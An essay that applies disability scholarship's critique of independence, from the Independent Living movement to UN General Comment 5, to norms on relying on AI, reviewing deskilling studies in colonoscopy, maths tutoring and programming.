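# Disability scholarship's critique of independence and what it implies for norms on relying on AI

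## Why independence is the usual measure of healthy AI use

An AI reliance norm is a rule or standard for how much and what kinds of reliance on AI are acceptable. It may appear in a company document, a research measure or a law. Under many of these norms, use counts as healthy if the person can manage without AI. Disabled activists and scholars have for decades disputed a similar standard applied to their own lives, the ability to manage without help. They argue that needing help is not in itself a harm, and that who controls the help matters more than whether a person needs it.

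One person gets around in a power wheelchair. Each morning, another types all of the day's tasks into a chatbot and follows the plan it gives them. If either person suddenly lost their tool, they could not get through the day as usual.

*Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* reports that between 45 and 63 percent of wheelchairs in use fail or need a repair at least once in six months. A user without a working chair loses access to work and school and may have to stay in bed. At the US Veterans Health Administration, about 40 percent of repairs took more than a month, and one repair to a caster, the small front wheel, took 210 days. People also look to AI for help with daily life. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (2026), one engineer said an AI tool would help him "break tasks into chunks and plan my day better". *Who's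 in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of people who rely on AI assistants to function from day to day.

Most people worry only about the planner, and few would tell the wheelchair user to use the chair less. The difference matters in 2026 because so many people use AI (Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone) and because companies, researchers and lawmakers are writing the norms for relying on it. These norms will apply to people who plan with AI for convenience and to people who cannot plan without it.

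Need does not justify judging wheelchair use and AI use by different standards, because it varies among the users of both. People assume that wheelchair users cannot walk and that someone who plans with AI could write a list themselves, and often they are right. But *Physical risk factors influencing wheeled mobility in children with cerebral palsy* (Rodby-Bousquet, Paleg and colleagues, 2016) found that in one group of Swedish children who could walk without aids, 36 percent still used manual wheelchairs outdoors. And some people plan with AI because they cannot reliably plan otherwise. The autistic users in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) had trouble starting tasks, keeping focus and organising their thoughts, and one liked being able to "outsource your executive functions".

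Reliability is a weaker justification, because wheelchairs often break. The one real difference is that anyone can see when a wheel has come off, while a bad plan from an AI can look just like a good one.

The concern about control is harder to dismiss. Planning is close to deciding, so a person who lets an AI plan their day may give up some control over their own life, whereas a wheelchair goes wherever its user steers. The company behind a chatbot can also change the product or its price without asking. But these concerns would remain even if the person could plan perfectly well alone. People who worry about using AI to plan usually have a simpler concern, which is that someone who does it for long enough will lose the ability to plan.

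### The argument from lost ability

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. Reliance on AI reduces what a person can do unaided.
2. Being able to do less unaided is a harm.
3. So reliance on AI is harmful unless something outweighs it.

The conclusion allows exceptions, but only if the person relying on AI can show a benefit large enough to excuse the loss.

Premise 1 has experimental support. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved fraction problems with GPT-5, which had been given the answers, in a sidebar, and a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of them and the control group 74 percent. The rule for excluding weak participants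 may have inflated that gap, so the researchers repeated the trial with a pretest. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the control group 77 percent. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the randomised groups.

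*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Participants who asked for AI help did worse once that help was removed, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

These experiments are short, with the fractions sessions lasting about a quarter of an hour, and they show most directly that people who skip practice miss its benefits. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such studies "do not by themselves establish durable skill loss". It also cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres, where the rate at which doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards. That comparison covers working professionals over a longer period, but it is observational,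 and other things may have changed in the meantime. Premise 1 is plausible for some tasks and some ways of using AI, but as a claim about reliance in general it goes well beyond the data. Later sections test it further.

The argument does explain why people treat the two cases differently. A wheelchair takes no ability away from someone who could never walk, so premise 1 is false of that person and the conclusion does not follow. But premise 2 still implies that being able to do less unaided is a harm to the wheelchair user, whatever caused it and however good the chair. It also implies that needing an interpreter, or a personal assistant to get out of bed, is a harm. Disability scholars criticize premise 2 because it makes an ordinary fact about disabled people's lives count against those lives.

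Critics of this measure object partly to the word "unaided". *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) reports critical disability scholars' view that a power wheelchair user's "independent" mobility depends on paved roads, electricity and people who do maintenance. The same is true of anyone who drives to work. Short, a disabled researcher in AI and robotics, writes in *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies* that no one is fully independent, and that disabled people's needs are easier to see because they fall outside what is typical.

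A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that it need not assume anyone ever acts without support. The defender can compare what a person could do last year with what they can do now, given the same roads and electricity, and point out that someone who has lost an ability is more exposed if the help stops. But this reply makes the harm a matter of risk, and the size of the risk varies with the ability and the help. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, do not count losing the skill of navigating by the stars while gaining GPS as a loss of power over one's life.

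### Reliance, dependence and overreliance

Reliance means using a person or tool to get something done and counting on it to work. It may be light or heavy, chosen or forced. Dependence is reliance so strong that the person could not meet an important need if the help stopped. The wheelchair user and the planner both depend on their tools in this sense, but calling them dependent does not imply that they should or shouldn't be.

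Discussions of AI often confuse dependence with overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or by delegating a decision that the user should have made. One of its examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a model had invented. In the narrow sense, overreliance means only accepting wrong output, and the remedy is better checking or a better model.

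People can depend on AI even when all its outputs are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" to mean substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning, and they note that it can occur without overreliance, and vice versa. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a schedule once a year and misses a train because the schedule had the wrong time has overrelied on the chatbot without depending on it. Someone who cannot organise a day without the chatbot, but reads and corrects each plan, depends on it heavily and may never overrely on it. More accurate models should make errors like the missed train rarer, but they do not reduce dependence and may well increase it, since people depend more on things that work.

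Ibrahim and colleagues also ask why people don't much mind that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. They suggest that calculators are highly reliable, the skill is contained, and errors usually do little harm. Language models differ because they are not yet reliably correct, and because the abilities at risk, such as critical reasoning and judgement, support many others. The second reason is the stronger ground for treating a planner's dependence as special, because it would hold even if the models made no mistakes, while the first weakens as models improve.

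### The medical and social models of disability

Disability studies examines what disability is and what follows from it. Much of the field's work starts from a contrast between two models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry sets out. On the medical model, disabled people's limitations result mainly from the condition of their bodies or minds, which suggests correcting that condition. On the social model, the limitations result from the relation between people with impairments and a society that excludes or fails to accommodate them. The British group Union of the Physically Impaired against Segregation gave the best-known statement of the social model in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people".

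On the medical model, the wheelchair user is in bed because they cannot walk, while on the social model it is because the repair took 210 days and nobody lent them another chair. *Review and assessment of policies and practices*, on equipment for people with spinal cord injuries in Canada, reports an unmet need for timely repairs and adequate replacement equipment in many provinces. In the case of the AI planner, a medical explanation would be weak executive function or a skill that is wasting away. A social explanation would also include the job's scattered meetings and shifting deadlines, and the reasons one person has to keep track of them from memory. A reliance norm that tests only what users can do without the AI is closer to the medical model, because it places the problem in the user.

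Several disability scholars argue that stronger versions of the social model understate the effects of impairment itself, such as pain, which a ramp does not relieve. Others reply that the model never denied impairment and only reserves the word "disability" for exclusion and oppression. The 1976 statement covers only physical impairments, and the Stanford entry traces a long neglect of intellectual and psychiatric disability back to it. This neglect matters for AI because many people who plan with AI would place themselves in those groups. The social model also does not refute premise 2 on its own, since one can agree that society causes most of the disadvantage and still think it better to need less from society.

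Disability justice goes further on that point. Disabled activists of colour and queer disabled activists began this movement, which puts interdependence and collective access ahead of individual rights alone. The plain-language version of Sins Invalid's *10 Principles of Disability Justice* says that "we work together and rely on each other to survive and get free". Here reliance is part of how people get free, whereas under premise 2 it could only be a drawback. The principles are also openly anti-capitalist, so it would be a mistake to read them as endorsing reliance on a large company's product.

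### Assistive technology and functional independence

Assistive technology is any device or software that helps a disabled person do something that would otherwise be hard or impossible. Jang and colleagues, who analysed 90 research papers on its social side, describe the field's long-standing goal as functional independence, which means completing tasks without relying on other people. Researchers measured success by task completion, error rates and the time a user took to become independent. Jang and colleagues see the same outlook in the *Technology-Related Assistance for Individuals With Disabilities Act of 1988*, in which the U.S. Congress defined a device by whether people use it to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities". The Act is somewhat broader than that goal, because the first benefit Congress listed was "greater control over their own lives", which is closer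 to what the disability movement came to mean by independence.

Even the older goal of functional independence differs from the goal in AI reliance norms, because it meant doing without other people while still using a device. Rodby-Bousquet and colleagues counted 125 of the 166 children who used power wheelchairs outdoors as independent, while someone else pushed 755 of the 838 who used manual ones. By that measure, the power chair makes the child independent. When Liu and colleagues measure "independent performance", they take the AI away first. That is a reasonable test for a pupil practising fractions, who is there to learn them. It would be an odd way to assess how well a wheelchair user gets about, although clinicians once came close to it by providing power chairs only after walking and then manual chairs had failed.

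The 1988 Act's definition of assistive technology includes products bought "off the shelf". It therefore covers a chatbot that an engineer with ADHD uses to get through the working day, but not the same chatbot used in the same way by a colleague without a disability. A norm of testing people with the AI switched off would apply to both of them in the same way.

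## Independence as control over one's life rather than doing things alone

Most people use "independence" to mean self-sufficiency, or doing things without help. Taking away someone's tools to see how they manage tests self-sufficiency. Since the 1970s, disabled activists have used the word to mean decisional control, or deciding what happens in one's life, and when and how, regardless of who or what carries it out. A nursing-home resident who can wash and dress alone but must be in bed by eight is largely self-sufficient but has little decisional control.

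### The Independent Living movement

The Independent Living movement began in Berkeley, California, where disabled students and graduates of the university opened the first Center for Independent Living in 1972. Polio had paralysed one of the founders, Ed Roberts, from the neck down, and he slept in an iron lung. Rehabilitation could not teach Roberts to dress himself, so he could never be independent if independence meant self-sufficiency. *Understanding the Social Model of Disability Past Present and Future* (Barnes, 2019) describes how disabled people also became a political force in Sweden, Britain and Japan as affluence and medical advances increased their numbers. In Britain they campaigned mainly against residential care and professional control.

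The movement wanted personal assistance instead of institutions. A disabled person hires a personal assistant to do what they would otherwise do with their own body, such as washing, cooking or turning pages. Unlike a care worker, who follows a care plan, the assistant follows the disabled person's instructions, even if that means making breakfast at noon. *Challenging “The Hands of Technology”* (Moyà-Köhler and Domènech, 2022) sums up disabled people's demand as one for hands "subordinate to their ability to decide".

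The movement's standard example is a woman who takes two hours to dress alone. With an assistant she dresses in fifteen minutes, and she uses the time she saves to work. She would have scored higher on a scale of self-care before she hired the assistant, but the movement considers her more independent now because she spends her morning the way she wants to.

It matters that she chose this. Jang and colleagues point out that people can also be forced into self-reliance, as she would be if nobody paid for the assistant. They cite research in which wheelchair users preferred a carer to do a task when using the device took more effort than it was worth. But one participant in the Royal Society's *Imagined futures for digital AT*, who had several different carers a day, wanted a permanent device at home instead of a "constant stream of strangers". All of them want control over how they get help,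 and counting only the tasks they do without other people would not measure that control.

The dressing example is an easy case, though, because she could still dress herself if the assistant didn't turn up. She relies on help without depending on it. Roberts had no such fallback, and the movement's claim has to hold for him too.

### Oliver and Reindal on what professionals measure

Michael Oliver, a disabled British sociologist, argued in *Social Policy and Disability* (1988) that the economy, legislation and the professions produce dependency. Factory work imposed a speed and a timetable that shut out many disabled people who had worked before, and workhouses and asylums then held people who could not work. When Oliver wrote, the British government would help fit an individual disabled worker to a job, but Ford could not claim a grant to make its assembly line usable by everyone. Professionals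 came only at certain times to help with toileting, dressing or a meal, and job boundaries limited what they would do.

Oliver also noticed that people use the word "dependent" selectively. If being economically unproductive makes someone dependent, the British royal family are dependent, yet only their fiercest critics call them that. Professionals who work with disabled people also depend on them for their jobs and salaries.

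Professionals and disabled people both say they want independence, but Oliver thought professionals meant washing, dressing, toileting, cooking and eating without assistance, while disabled people meant controlling their lives and making the decisions. The American activist Judith Heumann described independence in this second sense as "a mind process not contingent upon a normal body". In a later essay, *The Disability Movement and the Professions*, Oliver added that governments mean self-reliance and not being a burden on the state.

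By the end of the paper, Oliver must be using "dependency" to mean a lack of control over the help one gets. He claims that services offering choice and control are the only way to remove dependency permanently, and such services would not enable anyone to dress alone. His thesis that social arrangements produce dependency is much easier to believe in this sense. If dependency meant needing help, the thesis would be too strong, since Roberts would have needed someone to dress him under any economic system. The paper analyses British policy and has little data of its own, so its claim to cover all industrial societies is less secure.

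Yildiz and Gerling (2026), in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI*, credit the same contrast to the Norwegian scholar Solveig Reindal, who also found that professionals measured independence by self-care, while disabled people used the word to mean control over decisions. A therapist and a client can therefore agree on independence as the goal, yet the therapist may spend months teaching the client to fasten buttons when the client wants help finding a flat.

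People still confuse the two meanings. Jang and colleagues found that research papers on assistive technology often use "autonomy" to mean doing things without help, when it ought to mean acting on one's own values. Krhutová, in *Personal Autonomy and Disability*, notes that people may mistake greater physical dependence for less autonomy. Moyà-Köhler and Domènech quote Romañach, an Independent Living activist in Spain with tetraplegia, who blamed this confusion for putting people in institutions when they could not perform many tasks but were fully capable of making decisions.

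### Article 19 and General Comment 5

International law has adopted the activists' meaning of independence. Article 19 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, headed *Living independently and being included in the community*, requires states to ensure that disabled people can choose where and with whom they live. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives the fullest official interpretation of the article in its *General comment No. 5* (2017). The comment is not binding in the way the Convention is, but the Committee uses it to assess governments, as it did with Azerbaijan in 2024, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance.

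The Committee describes independent living as the freedom to choose and control how one lives, and writes that it should not be "interpreted solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself". Its examples include choosing whether to sleep in, keep pets or have candles on the table.

For support to count as personal assistance, the disabled person must control the money and either choose a provider or act as the employer. They decide who does what, when and how. They also recruit, train and supervise their assistants, and don't have to share them with anyone. Even if they contract out the employer's duties, questions about the assistance must still go to them. The Committee identifies institutions by how they work as well as by their size, so even an individual home can be one if its resident has no say over who helps them and must follow a rigid routine.

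According to the Committee, many services carry the label "independent living" without meeting these conditions. Mladenov (2025), in *Critical theory and Independent Living*, lists this misuse of the movement's terms and cuts to personal assistance among the present barriers to independent living. Even when services follow the model faithfully, disabled people need a budget and something to choose from. *The Right to Independent Living and being included in the Community*, a review of the General Comment, finds a gap in how the Comment treats the growing market in disability services. Oliver had doubted that buying care like groceries would give disabled people control, because supermarkets stock what suits their typical customers.

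The Committee's guidelines state that institutionalization must never be considered a "choice" (United Nations, 2022). Ruling out this option is consistent with a right to choose because an institution takes away the daily decisions that the right exists to protect. On this view, a person does not keep control of their life by making one decision that gives up all the later ones.

### The argument for directed help

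The movement's case for its definition can be put as a short argument.

1. Independence is valuable because it lets people live by their own decisions.
2. Other people, or machines, can carry out a person's decisions.
3. So help under a person's own direction takes away nothing that makes independence valuable.

This argument works only if living by one's own decisions is all that makes independence valuable. Some people also value doing things themselves because they enjoy cooking, for example, or hate having anyone else in the bathroom. The movement can answer that people can decide to do these things themselves while the assistant waits outside. It has a harder time answering people who value self-sufficiency as protection in case the help stops, because giving good instructions does not ensure that an assistant turns up.

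Someone who decides to learn fractions or get fit can't have an assistant do it for them. The argument therefore applies to things people want done, such as getting dressed, but not to things they want to be able to do themselves.

### People who cannot direct their help

Heumann's phrase makes independence depend on mental rather than physical ability, which may exclude people with severe intellectual disabilities. Romañach's protest has the same weakness. He argued that his ability to make decisions meant he didn't belong in an institution, but this argument doesn't help people who lack that ability.

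The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities replies that Article 19 covers everyone, whatever their intellectual capacity or need for support. People who communicate through facial expressions, body position or sounds must get help to form and convey their choices. This help is related to the supported decision-making that Article 12 of the Convention requires. The Committee's position also has a practical basis, because many of the decisions on its list need no abstract reasoning. A person who could never manage a bank account can still turn away from music they dislike.

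Moyà-Köhler and Domènech offer a different reply, based on fieldwork with a Barcelona service that supports people with intellectual disabilities in their own homes. The service put QR codes on appliances such as the microwave and the dishwasher, which played tutorials when scanned, so that residents would not have to ask staff. In more than twenty visits to one flat, the researchers never saw its two residents use the codes. When restaurants replaced their printed menus with QR codes during the pandemic, some users of the service already knew how the codes worked, and one of them taught his mother.

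The researchers conclude that autonomy is partly an ability to connect with people and things, and that technology supports it more by opening up a person's surroundings than by making up for a deficit. The evidence for this is thin. A support worker told them that residents had stopped watching the videos because they had learned to use the appliances, which would mean the codes had worked. The people they quote could also all discuss menus, so we can learn little from the study about people with the most severe disabilities. Bostad and Hanisch do consider such people in *Freedom and Disability Rights* (2016), and argue that to account for their lives, philosophers must think of freedom as dependence too.

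The objection shows that control over decisions can't fully explain what it means to live well with help. But it doesn't refute the argument for help that the recipient directs, because that argument implies nothing about help that someone else has to direct. Such help may still be good for the person who gets it, for reasons other than control.

### Whether control is still individualism

Reindal thought the redefinition kept too much of the idea it rejected, because a person who decides alone and has others carry out the decision is still the self-contained individual of Enlightenment philosophy. Reindal argued that people live in bodies and among other people, and that interdependence describes them better. Jang and colleagues add the practical worry that too much emphasis on independence can make the work of access a private matter.

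A defender can reply that decisional control does not require people to decide alone. They can consult friends and change their minds, as long as they have the final say over their own lives. Keeping the focus on control also matters politically. Yildiz and Gerling report a fear among disabled people that talk of interdependence will obscure the difference between the mutual reliance of non-disabled people and the dependence imposed on disabled people. For example, telling a resident that everyone is interdependent does not let them stay up until midnight.

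The reply is more convincing about decisions than about assistants, who have lives of their own. The Committee requires funding for personal assistance to take account of standards for decent employment, so even in its view the employer's control over assistants has limits.

### When an AI assists and when it decides

Short argues that disabled people's experience of giving and receiving help is a valuable guide to how everyone might relate to AI. The difference between making a decision and carrying it out is a good place to start.

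An AI resembles a personal assistant when the user has decided what should happen and the AI does it. Suppose a woman who can't type dictates a letter turning down a job, and an AI corrects the spelling and sends it. She has made every decision that matters. If she instead asks the AI whether to take the job and follows its recommendation, the decision came from the AI, and the argument for help that the user directs no longer applies.

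Many uses of AI are somewhere between these. An assistant dressing someone has few choices to make, but an AI asked to "write to my landlord about the damp" has many, such as whether to threaten legal action. Someone planning their day with an AI is directing it if they list their tasks, mark the ones that can't move and reorder the plan when it looks wrong, but not if they ask what to do and follow the answer, even if the resulting plan is the same.

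The same AI output can also help different people in different ways. If an autistic user has decided to clean the kitchen but can't get started, a list of steps helps them carry out that decision, roughly as a personal assistant helps someone who can't reach their feet put on their shoes. But for someone who hasn't decided what matters this week, a list from the same AI may take the place of their own decision.

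People can exercise control by letting an AI decide. People tell personal assistants to pick a shirt for them, and the Committee lets disabled people choose how much control to keep over their assistance. The choice remains theirs because they would notice a shirt they disliked and could ask for another. One useful check is whether the user could recognise a plan they didn't want and would change it. Someone who would accept any plan is not directing the AI. Whether they would approve of that arrangement on reflection is a separate question.

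An AI can also follow instructions without being under its user's control. If it reminds an old man to take his pills and tells his daughter when he doesn't, it may be carrying out her decisions rather than his. Even a chatbot that does what its user says doesn't meet the Committee's conditions for a personal assistant, because the company trains it and decides which tasks it will refuse. In this respect it is more like the services Oliver complained about, whose providers limited what their staff would do.

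### The Dundee framework

There is little research on how AI affects independent living. *Artificial intelligence and independent living* reports a small study from early 2024 by the European Network on Independent Living, based on 16 survey responses and a discussion among ten disabled people. *AI and disabled people's independent living* (2025), a framework from the University of Dundee, uses a review of recent literature and the social model of disability to map how AI enables and obstructs independent living. It finds that AI could make technological assistance more mainstream, affirm the mixing of human and machine, and make interdependence more visible. These benefits depend on dealing with the dangers of overvalued self-sufficiency, algorithmic injustice and techno-fetishism. Because the framework is based on a literature review, it can't show how common each danger is.

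Critics and sellers of AI can both overvalue self-sufficiency. Critics do so if they judge whether people's reliance on AI is healthy by how well they manage with it switched off. Companies do so if they promise to free disabled people from needing carers, and a funder could use that promise to justify cutting personal assistance. The Royal Society's participant would welcome a device in place of strangers, but someone else might lose an assistant they had chosen.

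Algorithmic injustice can affect people who never chose to rely on AI. If a local authority used biased software to set a disabled person's hours of assistance, that person could lose control over their day, and learning to give an AI better instructions would not help.

Techno-fetishism, roughly an excessive faith in technology, is much older than AI. Oliver's paper mentions wheelchairs designed by Lord Snowdon that paralysed people could not use. Disabled people would probably have spotted that problem before anyone built the chairs, and the Dundee framework calls for research into designing AI with them.

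## Whether dependence is in itself a harm

Ed Roberts directed his assistants, but he could not have got through a day without them, and a critic may think this dependence was bad for him however well he directed them. Several philosophers and historians of dependency disagree. They regard dependence as an ordinary part of life that industrial societies came to treat as a defect. The best evidence for the critic's view comes from studies in which people who worked with AI lost skills or failed to learn them.

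### Kittay on dependency and justice

The philosopher Eva Kittay set out her account of dependency in *Love's Labor* (1999), drawing partly on life with her daughter, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Everyone starts life unable to survive without care, and many people need it again when they are ill or old. Kittay calls this dependency inevitable because no way of organising society could get rid of it. Caring for someone also makes the carer dependent. A mother who can't leave her child alone has little time to earn money, so she needs support, which Kittay argues society owes her.

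John Rawls and the philosophers he influenced ask what rules free and equal adults would agree to for their mutual benefit. Kittay objects that this question excludes people who can't contribute in return and the people who look after them. As Yildiz and Gerling summarise her view, theories that tie dignity to independence leave out the value of dependency and care. Kittay thinks justice has to start from the fact of dependency rather than from an ideal of equal give and take.

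Kittay's argument is less useful for AI than for care because it concerns dependence that nobody can avoid, and many people who plan their day with a chatbot could avoid it. A critic can accept everything she says about infants and frail old people and still advise healthy adults to avoid unnecessary dependence. But that advice needs its own justification, because people take on avoidable dependence all the time and often gain from it. Most people in cities, for example, are better off leaving farmers to grow their food.

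### MacIntyre on acknowledging dependence

Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher best known for reviving virtue ethics, held that people are dependent by nature and develop autonomy through relationships and communities. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he describes how small children gradually learn to ask whether the things they want are worth wanting. Parents and teachers have to teach them this without knowing what they will get in return. An adult who can reason independently therefore owes this ability to years of depending on other people.

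MacIntyre concludes that people need both the virtues of independent reasoning and those of acknowledged dependence. The latter include generosity towards people in need, whether or not they can repay it, and knowing how to receive help, for example with gratitude and without resentment. He contrasts this with Aristotle's ideal of the great-souled man, who remembers the benefits he has given and forgets those he has received. MacIntyre thinks such a man deceives himself about how he came to be who he is.

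Critics of AI can use this account too. In MacIntyre's view, dependence on parents and teachers is good partly because it produces people who can judge for themselves. A chatbot that answers all of a student's questions and never gets the student to judge an answer would not develop that ability.

### Fraser and Gordon on the word "dependency"

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon traced how the use of the word "dependency" changed. In preindustrial English, people were dependent if they worked for someone else for a living. That covered most of the population, including servants and labourers. Being dependent implied low rank, but not that anything was wrong with the person, because only people with property were independent.

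When wage labour spread, white working men began to call themselves independent because they earned wages, although they relied on employers to pay them. "Dependent" now referred mainly to paupers, slaves, colonised people and housewives. Later, once the law no longer made women or black Americans subordinate, many Americans concluded that nothing in society forced anyone to be dependent, and they attributed any remaining dependence, especially on welfare, to the person's character.

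This history helps explain why, as Oliver noticed, hardly anyone calls the royal family dependent. It shows that the modern attitude is neither universal nor obvious, though a belief with a bad history can still be true. It also gives us reason not to be nostalgic. A preindustrial servant's dependence was normal and carried no special shame, but a cruel master could still make the servant's life miserable.

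### Three claims about dependence

Defenders of dependence often run together three claims:

- Everyone depends on others.
- Dependence is not shameful.
- Dependence does no harm.

Kittay and MacIntyre make a strong case that everyone depends on others. MacIntyre also argues that people shouldn't be ashamed of this, because the shame rests on a false picture of how people become capable adults. Fraser and Gordon support the same conclusion by showing where much of the shame came from.

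None of them shows that dependence is harmless, and this doesn't follow from the claims that everyone is dependent at some point and that dependence isn't shameful. Everyone falls ill at some point, and illness is still bad for people, just as a broken leg hurts even though it's nothing to be ashamed of. Kittay's own account suggests that dependence can do a lot of harm, because someone who can't survive without care will suffer if the carer is negligent or exhausted.

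The disability argument only needs the weaker claim that dependence is not *in itself* a harm. Suppose two women each have an assistant who dresses them in the morning. The help is equally good, each woman directs it, and it never fails. One of them could dress herself if she had to, and the other could not. The second woman seems to lack only an option that the first never uses. If the first woman enjoyed dressing herself now and then, the option would be worth something to her. Otherwise it is valuable mainly as insurance against the help failing, which never happens in this example.

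In practice, assistants fall ill, so the second woman is worse protected. How much this matters depends on how likely the help is to fail, how bad that would be and what else she could fall back on. Anyone who treats dependence as a risk has to take evidence of lost skill seriously, because losing a skill leaves a person with less to fall back on.

### Endoscopists after a period with AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for precancerous adenomas on a video of the bowel, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, which switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three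 months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a result that critics of AI often cite. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 percent lower in the second period. But Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which may be partly a return to the average after an unusually good period.

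Even with the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had any AI. This result is especially hard to interpret because the AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell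 to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The margins of error do not rule out a small loss, and the inexperienced endoscopists had over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden one.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls these results reassuring but points out that the study covers one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

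The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this could explain the different results, and that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. If they are right, the Poles may have lost concentration rather than ability, because people who usually have help may look less carefully on days without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

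### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. The students were in grades 9 to 11 in Turkey, according to Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor*. After a maths lesson, one group practised without AI, one used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and one used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints instead of answers. Practice grades were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127 percent higher with the tutor. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had practised without it. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

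The students had learned less from practising, apparently because they used the chatbot as a crutch, but they had not lost anything they used to know. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, notes that the sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum, which makes the result more realistic than one from a single laboratory session. AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, against 1.85 percent for those who got no help.

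In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers who already programmed regularly to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap the researchers put at 17 percent. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

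Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by six patterns of use. Four people had the AI write all their code, and they averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they averaged 24 percent. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, the developers did not need to know Trio for their jobs, and the researchers did not test help from a human colleague.

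Longer studies have mixed results. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed stronger signs tended to improve more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in these signs was associated with a reduction in improvement of about 6 percent of the average gain. He found no significant slowing among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with somewhat better team scores, though this result was borderline.

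Yao also describes two studies of people at work. Call-centre staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they started using it, so they seem to have learned from it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, the senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The effect of AI on skill seems to depend heavily on whether people still do the part of the work that teaches them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because it is much easier to observe people using existing skills than forming new ones.

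### What a test without the tool assumes

All of these studies measure what people can do without AI. Disability scholars have a general objection to measures like this. According to Yildiz and Gerling, these scholars ask whether disabled people really want to do things without support, or whether others just assume that this is better. On this view, anyone who tests people without their tools and counts a low score as damage has already assumed that people should be judged without them, so the test can't be evidence for that standard. For example, failing an eyesight test without glasses doesn't show that a short-sighted person drives badly with them.

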